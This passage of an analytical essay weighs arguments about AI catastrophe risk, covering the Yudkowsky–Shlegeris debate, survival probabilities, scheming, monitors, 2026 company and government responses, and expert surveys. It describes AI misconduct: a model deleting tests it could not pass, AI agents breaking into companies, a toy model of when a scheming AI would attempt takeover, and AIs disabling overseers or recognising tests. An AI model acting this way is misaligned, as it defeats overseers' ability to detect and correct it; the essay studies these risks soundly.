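Yudkowsky answered with a hypothetical example in which 24 things change between the systems whose failures people can survive and those whose failures they can't. Observant researchers notice early signs of twelve of the changes. Researchers imagine another six and deliberately produce them in the laboratory to study. Nobody foresees the last six. Two-thirds of the researchers' solutions survive those six changes, but the other third fail, and in his example those failures are fatal.

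He later gave examples of these changes: AI becomes smarter than any individual human and then smarter than humanity as a whole, one generation of models writes the next, and options become available that never were during training.

The figures are made up, but they make the argument easier to examine. If each unforeseen change is fatal with probability q, independently of the rest, then the chance of surviving all six is

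P(survival) = (1 − q)^6.

| Chance that each unforeseen change is fatal (q) | Survival with six changes | Survival with two changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89% | 96% |
| 10% | 53% | 81% |
| 33% | 9% | 44% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 25% |

Both men could accept the formula. They disagree mainly about q, but also about how many surprises there will be. Shlegeris doubted that two dozen things would change at all, because machine learning doesn't normally have many large discontinuities. When Yudkowsky asked whether he expected the changes to be spaced far enough apart that only one thing would break at a time, Shlegeris said he definitely did not.

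With six surprises, the chance of catastrophe reaches 90% only if q, the chance that any one surprise is fatal, is at least about 32%. Anyone who holds the near-certainty claim on these grounds therefore has to believe that q is about that high or that there will be many more than six surprises. Someone who thinks q is 10% should still be very frightened, but the chance of catastrophe would then be about 47%, which is far from certain.

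The survival figures also depend on the six changes being independent. If either all six are fatal for the same underlying reason or none are, the chance of survival is 1 − q, which is 50% in the bottom row instead of 1.6%.

Another participant questioned whether failed solutions would lead to death, since good safeguards should back each other up. If five safeguards each have an independent one-in-three chance of failing, and survival requires all five to work, the chance of survival is about 13%. If any one of them is enough, for instance because each is a monitor that can trigger a shutdown, the chance is 99.6%. With real safeguards, the chance will be somewhere in between. A flaw that makes one monitor miss a threat may make the others miss it too, and *The Problem* warns that a superintelligence could prepare many takeover attempts at once and would need only one to succeed.

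The two also disagreed about what the record so far shows. Yudkowsky said that alignment techniques were already failing, since one of Anthropic's models was deleting tests that its code couldn't pass. Shlegeris replied that people had predicted this kind of cheating for years. He would worry more if every tenfold increase in effective computing power brought some strange new behaviour that researchers couldn't find in weaker models even after going back to look. He didn't think that had happened often. Yudkowsky replied that what people could have found doesn't matter, because missing a single fact is enough to kill everyone.

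Shlegeris has the stronger argument logically. He asked what would happen if progress were gradual and people were careful, and the dragon example doesn't show that they would fail. But Yudkowsky is right that a forecast has to be based on what developers will actually notice, which is less than what they could notice.

### Smooth capability, sudden danger

An AI, unlike a space probe, may be able to detect when it is being tested. Yudkowsky compares such a test to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether they would steal a billion.

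Danger can therefore appear abruptly even if capability grows smoothly. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 40. It has a reason to attempt a takeover only when its chance of success is above 40%. If that chance starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points with each new model, the first eight models cooperate, giving their developers eight reassuring results in a row. The ninth is only slightly stronger than the eighth, but it attempts a takeover, with a 45% chance of success.

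With different values, the outlook is more hopeful. An AI that gained little from cooperating might attempt a takeover with only a 5% chance of success, and would probably fail in a way that alerted everyone. Carlsmith notes that the ability to take over comes in degrees, so there may be a series of systems with steadily better odds and no definite first critical try. Developers can also stage fake opportunities to take over and see what the model does, though these tests work only if the model can't recognise them.

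Shlegeris accepts that this is the frightening case. If an AI is working against its developers, whether they see a problem depends on whether it expects to win. He wants to make sure that, by the time an AI could win, it isn't working against them, which would make the leap much less dangerous.

On this view q depends on whether the AI is scheming (pretending to be aligned so that it can gain power later). An unforeseen change is more like an ordinary engineering fault if the AI isn't scheming, but a scheming AI will be looking for the fault. In the same discussion Greenblatt put the chance of scheming at about 40% for systems good enough to take over alignment research, if developers made no special effort to prevent scheming. If, purely for illustration, the chance of survival is 9% with scheming and 89% without, the overall chance is about 57%. Someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe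 must therefore be nearly certain of scheming too, or think that ordinary faults are also deadly.

### What practice can do

Having one try doesn't by itself make failure likely. Carlsmith points out that the first sip from a bottle of water is a critical try, because the drinker couldn't learn from being poisoned, but poison in bottled water is very rare. People also landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after a lot of practice in similar enough conditions. A commenter replying to *Irretrievability* noted that in Yudkowsky's example of the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany got around in 1940, Germany also had only one try at its invasion plan and succeeded.

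Yudkowsky and Soares accept that first attempts sometimes succeed. In a passage quoted in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they attribute those successes to robust tools and strong predictive theories, which they say AI research lacks. This belief therefore relies heavily on the previous one, because the less people understand about why their alignment methods work, the less they can infer from a test about untested situations.

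Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a way to manage without such a theory. Even if developers can't solve alignment, they could build enough safeguards to notice and correct a misaligned model, including after deployment. Yudkowsky would probably object with his story of the Viking 1 lander, whose software could be updated by radio. The lander had worked on Mars for six years when, in 1982, an update meant to help its ageing battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and nobody could send another update. A plan to correct mistakes later fails if a mistake disables the means of correction, and a scheming AI would have a reason to cause such a mistake.

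Others hope to break the leap into smaller ones by having each generation of AI help align the next. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes a critic who envisages this ("FOOM" is slang for a sudden intelligence explosion). Greenblatt estimates that if AI systems as good as the best human experts did three million years' worth of work per year, and a fifth of it went to alignment, they would produce in two months roughly what 10,000 top experts could do in eight years. But those systems would have to be aligned well enough to try hard on work that people can't easily check.

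A handover like this makes it unclear which try is the critical one. Greenblatt lists three candidates: the handover as a whole, the first time that AI systems could win if they all conspired, and the superintelligence that they eventually build. The alignment researcher Sam Marks prefers to think in rounds, where each new level of capability brings some chance of irreversible catastrophe, and earlier work with weaker systems can lower that chance substantially. The rounds end with a catastrophe, or when AI systems take over the job and can handle it properly.

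Risk still accumulates across steps. Ten steps with a 5% risk of failure each leave about a 60% chance of getting through all ten. Smaller steps therefore help only if the risk per step falls enough to outweigh the larger number of steps. It could well do so, since a smaller step leaves less room for surprises, but that depends on developers using the time between steps.

Yudkowsky told Shlegeris that it hardly matters whether two more years of testing would be enough for Anthropic, because the company won't get them, and he doubts they would be enough anyway. He conceded that if the optimists were right about the technology and wrong only about society, a less drastic policy than a worldwide shutdown might be best. Shlegeris himself expects AI companies to be far more reckless than the careful developers in his argument.

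## Doubt that governments and companies will respond in time

Shlegeris's expectation that AI companies will be reckless is a mild form of the last belief in the package, that institutions will not respond in time. Christiano, who rejects or softens most of the other beliefs, shares much of this one. The events of 2026 also tested it fairly directly, with an alarming incident and then a string of responses. (The same institutions have to deal with misuse and power concentration, so doubting them makes those risks look worse too.)

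### How a response could fail

People often don't respond to a danger when nobody else is responding. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano warns that there may be no "fire alarm" for AI, meaning a signal that lets everybody know at once that it is time to act. He thinks there probably won't be a strong consensus about dangerous systems until they already pose a meaningful risk of catastrophe every year. Companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it. Even people who worry about accidents tend to focus on the risks that sound least like science fiction, which are much less likely to be existential.

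People who see the danger may still be unable to act on it alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down by itself, and says the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by pausing for six weeks, and the pause would not stop a less cautious rival.

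Governments could stop all the rivals at once, but they are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. He points out that in only four years, AI has gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Christiano also thinks there is a good chance that the response will be useless even if everyone agrees about the risk. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very large stakes, and the COVID pandemic lowered his confidence. MIRI's *The Problem* says that even a well-funded crash programme on alignment would probably fail to identify solutions that work, because whoever ran it would need the expertise to tell good proposals from bad ones that people have strong incentives to oversell.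 It also says that shutdowns will become more expensive as the economy comes to depend on AI, so a late response would have to overcome more resistance than an early one.

### Forecasts of money and delay

Christiano quantified his doubts in December 2022, in a written discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture. He predicted that AI developers would spend 5 to 50% of their total investment on alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked. If the risks looked significant but subtle, he expected concern about them to delay AI by three to six months. In his median bad case, he expected a delay of one to two years. He thought a longer delay would be hard for institutional, political and social reasons.

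Alfour expected alignment to receive only 1 to 5% of investment, but agreed with Christiano about the delay. Alfour was more worried about what the money would buy, because funders find it hard to recognise good alignment work and outsiders can't easily tell spending on alignment from spending on public relations after a small accident.

Some of the gap between their spending forecasts therefore comes from what each would count as alignment. Suppose a company spends 20% of its budget on what it calls alignment, and Alfour would accept only a tenth of that spending as alignment. Alfour would then put the figure at 2%, and both forecasts would be right. Christiano suspected something like this during the discussion.

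Christiano and Alfour also disagreed about what would persuade companies to slow down. Christiano thought developers in 2022 were right that their existing systems posed very little risk, so nobody could persuade them to slow down by arguing that those systems were dangerous. He expected better evidence later. Exercises might show that an AI takeover had a real chance of success, or an AI in a laboratory might behave well until it was smart enough to disable its overseer, and then disable it. He thought such evidence would be enough to persuade the five big developers he named. Alfour expected people to dismiss anything that happened in a laboratory, and an AI outside the laboratory to wait until it would probably win before attempting a takeover.

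Christiano also feared an intermediate outcome in which somebody demonstrates the problem and people broadly accept it, but nobody can fix it quickly or say how large the risk is. As a result, the world pauses briefly and then carries on. The events of 2026 have looked a lot like this so far.

### What the companies did in 2026

In February, five months before the year's most serious incident, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. A promise doesn't offer much protection if the company can withdraw it before it is needed.

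In July, OpenAI's agents broke into companies including Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, notes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he thinks a more capable group of agents with similar misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. Writing in September, he feared that such a group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, which means as early as March 2027. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he says that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company.

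The break-in and the speed at which AI had begun to improve with AI's own help persuaded Amodei that the industry now has to slow down. He thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with Amodei by the evening of the day the essay came out. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier.

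Anthropic acted on the idea in November. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, although Amodei said that no incident had prompted this. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and other safety projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would initially set this waiting period at 60 to 90 days.

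Forecasters quickly estimated how much time these steps would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the project's model separately for *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Step | Median delay, AI Futures Project | Delay to superintelligence, Gould and Bostock |
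|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities | not estimated |
| 14-day wait after every new model | about 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60 to 90-day wait after every new model | about 2 months for AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

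The pretraining delay adds so little time because research continues in the meantime. The AI Futures Project thinks 2 to 3 days is a slight underestimate, but even a week would be small. A waiting period adds more time because it applies to each new model, though researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The figures for both waiting periods assume that developers maintain them throughout takeoff. Both sets of estimates also rely on the same model, so they don't confirm each other.

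Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. By Gould and Bostock's figures, each day of a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 days, and each day of a 60-day wait delays it by 2.1 days. At the 60-day rate, companies would have to wait nearly six months after every model to gain a full year. They would probably have to wait even longer, because each day seems to gain less as the wait gets longer. The mathematician Olle Häggström had already compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After seeing the 14-day offer, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

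Anthropic's steps so far add up to a much shorter delay than the three to six months Christiano expected if the risks looked subtle. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would produce a delay about that long. His forecast may still prove right, but that now depends on legislation.

The spending forecasts are harder to judge. If Anthropic had 2,000 technical employees, to pick an illustrative number, moving 100 of them to safety would shift 5% of the total, in addition to those already working on it. That would be consistent with the bottom of Christiano's range, though Alfour would want to know what work those 100 people were doing.

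*AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on news of its six-week delay. That doesn't fit the view that investors punish any company that slows down, though one morning's trading is weak evidence and a long delay would cost far more.

On November 30, the day Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They would measure ability by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied within four days. He published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that the measure is easy to game. Although the two rivals responded quickly, the proposal does not yet bind anyone, and METR's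 review of Anthropic suggests that no company would currently find it easy to demonstrate adequate safeguards.

Another question is whether companies should be in charge of this at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning it. A slowdown agreed now could help keep Anthropic in front. That is a reason to want somebody else to set the terms, though it doesn't make Amodei insincere or the plan bad.

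### What governments did in 2026

The most abrupt government action came before the break-in. According to Parekh's September newsletter, the American government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June and then restricted OpenAI's. If this is accurate, a government can act against a particular model almost at once. It is much less clear that this would prevent a takeover, because a company that can't sell a model may still use it internally and train the next one.

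On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). President Trump called it "morally binding". The pact leaves room for future laws. Amodei said it was only a start, whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as an accomplishment in itself.

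The accord came quickly, less than three months after the break-in, but it relies mainly on companies policing themselves. Basu notes that on the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Self-policing is bad at catching this kind of failure. Some of the accord's content has been useful, though. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, and that the accord recommends similar steps across the industry.

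California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Filing within four months is quick for a lawsuit, but the case could take years. Lawsuits also work partly by deterrence, so they should make companies more careful about accidents that people could sue over afterward. They can do much less to prevent an existential catastrophe, because no court would be left to hear the case.

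The United States and China have also started to talk about AI. In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account of the talks, China said AI should always stay under human control. A thorough pessimist would not have predicted talks between the two leaders so soon after a first serious incident. But neither country has announced a limit on its own developers as a result, or a way to check the other's developers.

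On November 30 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use of AI. Britain plans to pursue it through its G20 presidency in 2027. Even if that goes well, the negotiations could easily run past March, when the period that worries Amodei begins. As described so far, the compact would not limit how capable an AI system may be.

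Companies and governments reacted within months, mostly with nonbinding measures. Whether that counts as failure depends on how much time alignment needs. If Amodei is right that a year or two would make a big difference, a legal waiting period several times longer than Anthropic's, together with the embedded evaluators, might achieve a fair part of what is needed. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international deal. MIRI could easily see alignment taking several generations of researchers, and by that standard the entire response in 2026 was negligible.

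### Asking doubtful institutions for a halt

People who hold this package of beliefs doubt that governments will manage even modest measures, yet many of them ask those governments for a worldwide halt, which would require one of the most demanding agreements in history. Christiano agrees that not building powerful AI is a difficult policy because it needs a kind of international coordination that has often failed, even when the stakes were obvious and countries had less to gain by cheating.

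MIRI's first answer is that its doubt applies only to what happens by default. *The Problem* concedes that a halt is "a large ask" and proposes the off switch as a smaller first step. MIRI hopes the switch will attract people who don't support a ban, since it would also help in lesser emergencies. The essay's examples are bots spreading misinformation during a public health crisis, and AI systems getting stuck in loops with each other and slowing down the internet. A government could build the switch for those reasons and decide later whether to use it for a halt. But having the switch wouldn't make anyone willing to use it, and MIRI says it also has to be used soon enough.

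A second answer is that every alternative relies on institutions too. Keeping a careful company in the lead requires somebody to check that it is careful, and approving models one by one requires government officials who can tell a safe model from one that only looks safe. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block dangerous models, but expects constant disputes over their decisions because the science of assessing these risks is so poor. A halt needs much more political will than either plan, but it might need less technical judgement, because counting chips is easier than assessing an AI's motives. People who mainly doubt that governments understand AI therefore have some reason to prefer a halt, but those who doubt that governments will make sacrifices have reason to expect it to fail.

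MIRI would add that if superintelligence would kill its builders along with everyone else, each government has a selfish reason to stop building it. A country that cheated on a treaty to halt development would then gain nothing, unlike in an ordinary arms race, where cheating may bring an advantage.

This works only for governments that accept something like MIRI's estimate of the danger. Suppose a government values winning the race at 1 and thinks catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning would be good. If p is the probability of catastrophe, building superintelligence looks better than nobody building it whenever

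(1 − p) − 10p > 0, or p < 1/11 ≈ 9%.

If the government expects a rival to build one anyway, holding back protects it less than a worldwide halt would, so it might race even at a higher p. Persuading the world's governments that the risk is real is therefore not enough to remove the incentive to race. They would have to believe the risk is large, and Christiano's point about fire alarms is a reason to doubt that they will all believe this in time.

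A halt would also have drawbacks even if every country complied. MIRI's researchers acknowledge several in the draft treaty they published in November 2025. A halt would mean losing beneficial uses of AI and America's technological lead, hurting industry and financial markets, and risking leaks of sensitive information to inspectors. It could also open some routes to authoritarian power, though the researchers think the present course opens more. Each drawback gives somebody a reason to oppose the treaty. Amodei calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first.

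The AI Futures Project tries to plan for the possibility that China refuses to slow down. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a slowdown. If China is determined to race regardless, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it can without losing. MIRI can't easily accept this fallback because it expects everyone to lose such a race.

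Someone can consistently believe that a halt is unlikely and that nothing else would work, though when a halt would be the best strategy to pursue is a separate question. But the doubt weakens the practical case for campaigning, since the less likely governments are to respond, the less a campaign can achieve. In 2022 Christiano criticised Yudkowsky for preferring a pivotal act to ordinary policy work. He thought this preference required extreme confidence about how governments behave, and that a major policy change, though historically unusual, was still much more likely than the overall chance Yudkowsky gave humanity of surviving. Yudkowsky has moved some way toward that view by campaigning for a treaty.

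### What governments can do before takeoff

Other pessimists say that takeoff may be too fast for governance to matter, because no parliament or company board can react to changes within weeks. The policy researcher David Manheim disagrees, and distinguishes the time left until takeoff begins from its speed once it has begun. A fast takeoff leaves little time for decisions while it is happening, so governments have to do the useful work beforehand. How much they can do depends on when takeoff starts.

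The nature of that work depends on how hard alignment is. If ordinary training produces well-behaved systems, governments mainly have to help people and AI systems follow shared rules, and in a fast takeoff their efforts soon stop mattering. If prosaic methods work but developers have to apply them carefully, someone must make sure that every early system goes through them. In a fast takeoff, this requires standards, monitoring and safety norms to be in place before the first such system exists. If only mathematically provable alignment would be safe, almost every early attempt is dangerous. Governments would then have to prevent those attempts, perhaps by monitoring developers intensively or limiting computing power, and in a fast takeoff they would have to act before it began.

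Manheim thinks some measures would help in all of these cases. Governments can track computing power and AI capabilities, push AI companies to improve their computer security, and encourage careful testing and deployment. But he admits that most governance efforts matter only if takeoff is slow and alignment is relatively easy, and that some could do harm if takeoff is fast and alignment is hard.

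On this view, some of the modest steps of 2026 are valuable as preparation, beyond any effect on the schedule. A hotline with China or an evaluator working inside a company delays nothing today, but it would be hard to set up during a crisis. MIRI's off switch is also preparation, and a government could build it without believing that catastrophe is nearly certain. The AI Futures Project values Anthropic's 14-day wait partly as practice for longer ones.

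Governance may come too late. Amodei thinks AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly used to build the next generation of AI. If that was the start of takeoff, the period in which Manheim expects governance to do the most good is already ending, and the Manchester Compact will come after that period.

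## Whether the beliefs go together: surveys and probabilities

Manheim's point about governance connects two of the five beliefs, because governments can do less during a fast takeoff. If all five supported each other in this way, doubting one would be a reason to doubt the rest.

But people could hold the beliefs together for other reasons. The beliefs may have a common cause, such as a general picture of what intelligence can do, or people may pick them up together from the same friends, forums and books. The explanation matters because evidence of a slow takeoff is also evidence against institutional failure if a fast takeoff really makes that failure more likely, but not if people merely learned both beliefs from the same essay.

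### Where one belief supports another

The belief about takeoff speed has the most connections to the rest of the package. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats takeoff partly as a question of whether people will see capabilities improving in time to respond. If a government needs two years to recognise a danger, pass a law and hire people to enforce it, the law will be in force for the last three years of a five-year takeoff. In a one-year takeoff, an equally competent government would act a year too late.

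A faster takeoff also gives researchers less practice before the first critical try. If a developer trains a new model every four months, researchers get about nine models to study during a three-year takeoff, but only one or two during a six-month takeoff. A fast takeoff also widens the leader's advantage, which makes a single decisive deployment more likely. People who doubt that institutions would act have a reason to expect a faster takeoff, since long waiting periods imposed by governments would slow it down.

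Sharp generalization is closely tied to the belief about current methods. If capabilities spread to new domains and good behaviour doesn't, the methods that produced the good behaviour are no longer enough, almost by definition. But current methods could also fail without a sharp left turn, for example through reward-seeking.

Some of the beliefs, though, don't require a fast takeoff. Alignment could be as hard in a takeoff of thirty years as in one of six months, because whether a training method gives a system the goals its developers intended depends on the method and the system. Speed affects only whether somebody finds a better method in time. Institutions can also fail when they have plenty of time. Governments have had decades of warning about climate change, and global emissions still rose for most of that period.

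Two of the beliefs are in tension. If one project were far ahead of all the others, its first dangerous system might decide everything, but AI might also be easier to regulate because a government would have only one company to oversee.

Believing in a fast takeoff and a decisive strategic advantage doesn't make someone put misalignment first, either. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a doctrine of national dominance that relies on both beliefs. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. A person who accepts this and expects the winner to control its AI has a reason to race. MIRI draws the opposite conclusion because it expects that nobody will control the AI.

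### Tools and agents

None of the surveys discussed here measured all five beliefs, so they can't show how strongly the five go together. They did measure some related opinions.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who responded rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading a short passage about AI. Field found two clusters of opinion. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation and to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

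This looks like the result of a common cause, because a person's basic picture of AI could determine their answers to several questions. But none of the nine statements was about takeoff speed, sharp generalization, a single decisive deployment or institutions. The statements about goals and turning AI off are the closest to the package of beliefs, and they only touch on whether current alignment methods will be enough.

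The clusters are also loose. Field counted two opinions as connected if their correlation was at least 0.25, and a correlation of 0.25 means that one opinion accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many people didn't fit neatly into either cluster. At least 20% must have agreed both that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that such risks are generally overstated, since 77% agreed with the first statement and 43% with the second.

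Some of the clustering may come from the choice of participants. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. On a five-point scale, they rated their agreement that people can always turn off misbehaving AIs at 1.29 on average, compared with 2.93 among academics. They were also much less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. Even if these two opinions were unrelated both among safety researchers and among everyone else, the gap between the groups would produce a correlation of about 0.15 in the whole sample.

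Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Only 15% of the participants who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But scepticism could instead cause the unfamiliarity, since people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it. The survey's reading passages had little effect on participants' opinions, though a short passage is a weak test and only 87 participants reached the final third of the survey.

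### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked them to work out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The worried group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing good as effectively as possible.

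The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Similarly, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion at the institute's earlier and larger tournament, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

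Persuasion doesn't explain all of the drop from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, which had made them more hopeful about institutions.

The forecasts defined catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse of the population or economy lasting at least a million years. If AI took permanent control and billions of people went on living comfortably, that wouldn't count. Some of the sceptics' very low figures may therefore reflect doubts about extinction more than confidence that people will stay in charge.

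Rosenberg and colleagues identified four main sources of disagreement: when AI will far exceed humans in every relevant domain, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The second is related to alignment, and the fourth is close to the package's belief about institutions.

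The disagreement about timing is partly about takeoff, or how quickly very capable AI would become dominant. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried. But when asked for the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

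Participants also estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The worried group's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower estimate than every worried participant. Six of the worried participants thought such growth would make catastrophe less likely, while five thought it would make catastrophe more likely. Rapid growth could be a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, or that dangerous AI was close. Economic growth isn't the same as takeoff, but this split is a reason not to assume that everyone who expects rapid change is alarmed by it.

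These disagreements stemmed from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. One participant called these two styles of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure". Sceptics list the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while the worried group lists the things that must all go right for humanity to survive.

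The choice between assuming failure by default and assuming success by default can matter more than any individual estimate. Suppose four independent steps each have a 50% chance of going wrong. The probability of catastrophe is about 6% if catastrophe requires all four to go wrong, but about 94% if survival requires all four to go right. Someone who starts by assuming failure will probably find most of the package of beliefs plausible, and evidence about a single step, such as the speed of takeoff, may not change that assumption much.

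### The company people keep

The same project produced some evidence about peer influence. Participants considered how their own estimates of existential risk would change if, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, had halved theirs. The median worried participant would cut their estimate from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. The sceptics expected to learn most from finding out whether superforecasters had changed their minds.

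Participants may have taken a change of mind by people they trusted as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. Rosenberg and colleagues think this more likely than conformity. It is a reasonable way to learn, but if somebody accepts all five beliefs because the same few people find them convincing, one mistake in those people's judgement could affect all five.

Opinions also seem to vary between research communities. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), people who knew the Chinese AI research community reported widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion. One Chinese professor said that companies there mostly wanted to use AI to make money. Several European interviewees were sceptical too, and one contrasted this with the Silicon Valley mindset. The sample was too small to establish a regional pattern. If there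 is one, it could be due to social influence or to people in Silicon Valley knowing more about the most advanced models.

People who choose to answer questions about AI risk may also be unusual. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before an event at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was between 40 and 60%. Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers a similar question in 2023, and the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The event probably attracted people who were already worried, though the questions were also worded a little differently and AI had advanced between the two surveys.

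Similar caution applies to a February 2026 survey of people attending a summit on existential risk, many of them leaders in the field. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. People who expected AGI sooner tended to estimate a higher risk. The correlation between expected date and estimated risk was −0.25, but with so few respondents, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero. The correlation also concerns when AGI will arrive, not how fast takeoff will be afterwards.

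The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems at the margin, which is close to the priority claim. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), the average was −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI and +0.78 for takeover by humans using AI. So although the group was very worried about AI, on average it did not want more resources to go to work on misalignment. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less.

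A small negative score is compatible with the priority claim, since respondents could still think that misalignment should remain the largest item in the budget. Some may also have imagined dividing a fixed budget and others a growing one. One critic complained that the organisers had drawn attendees largely from one intellectual circle and given them widely read memos in favour of more work on human takeover. The organisers accepted that this could have had some influence, but thought many people had probably answered before reading the memos.

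### What safety researchers and other AI researchers worry about

An older survey comes closer to putting several of the package's beliefs into one question. In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* to 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely various scenarios were to explain it. In the scenario named after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a single AI with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of world domination. This scenario combines a fast takeoff, failed alignment and a single winner.

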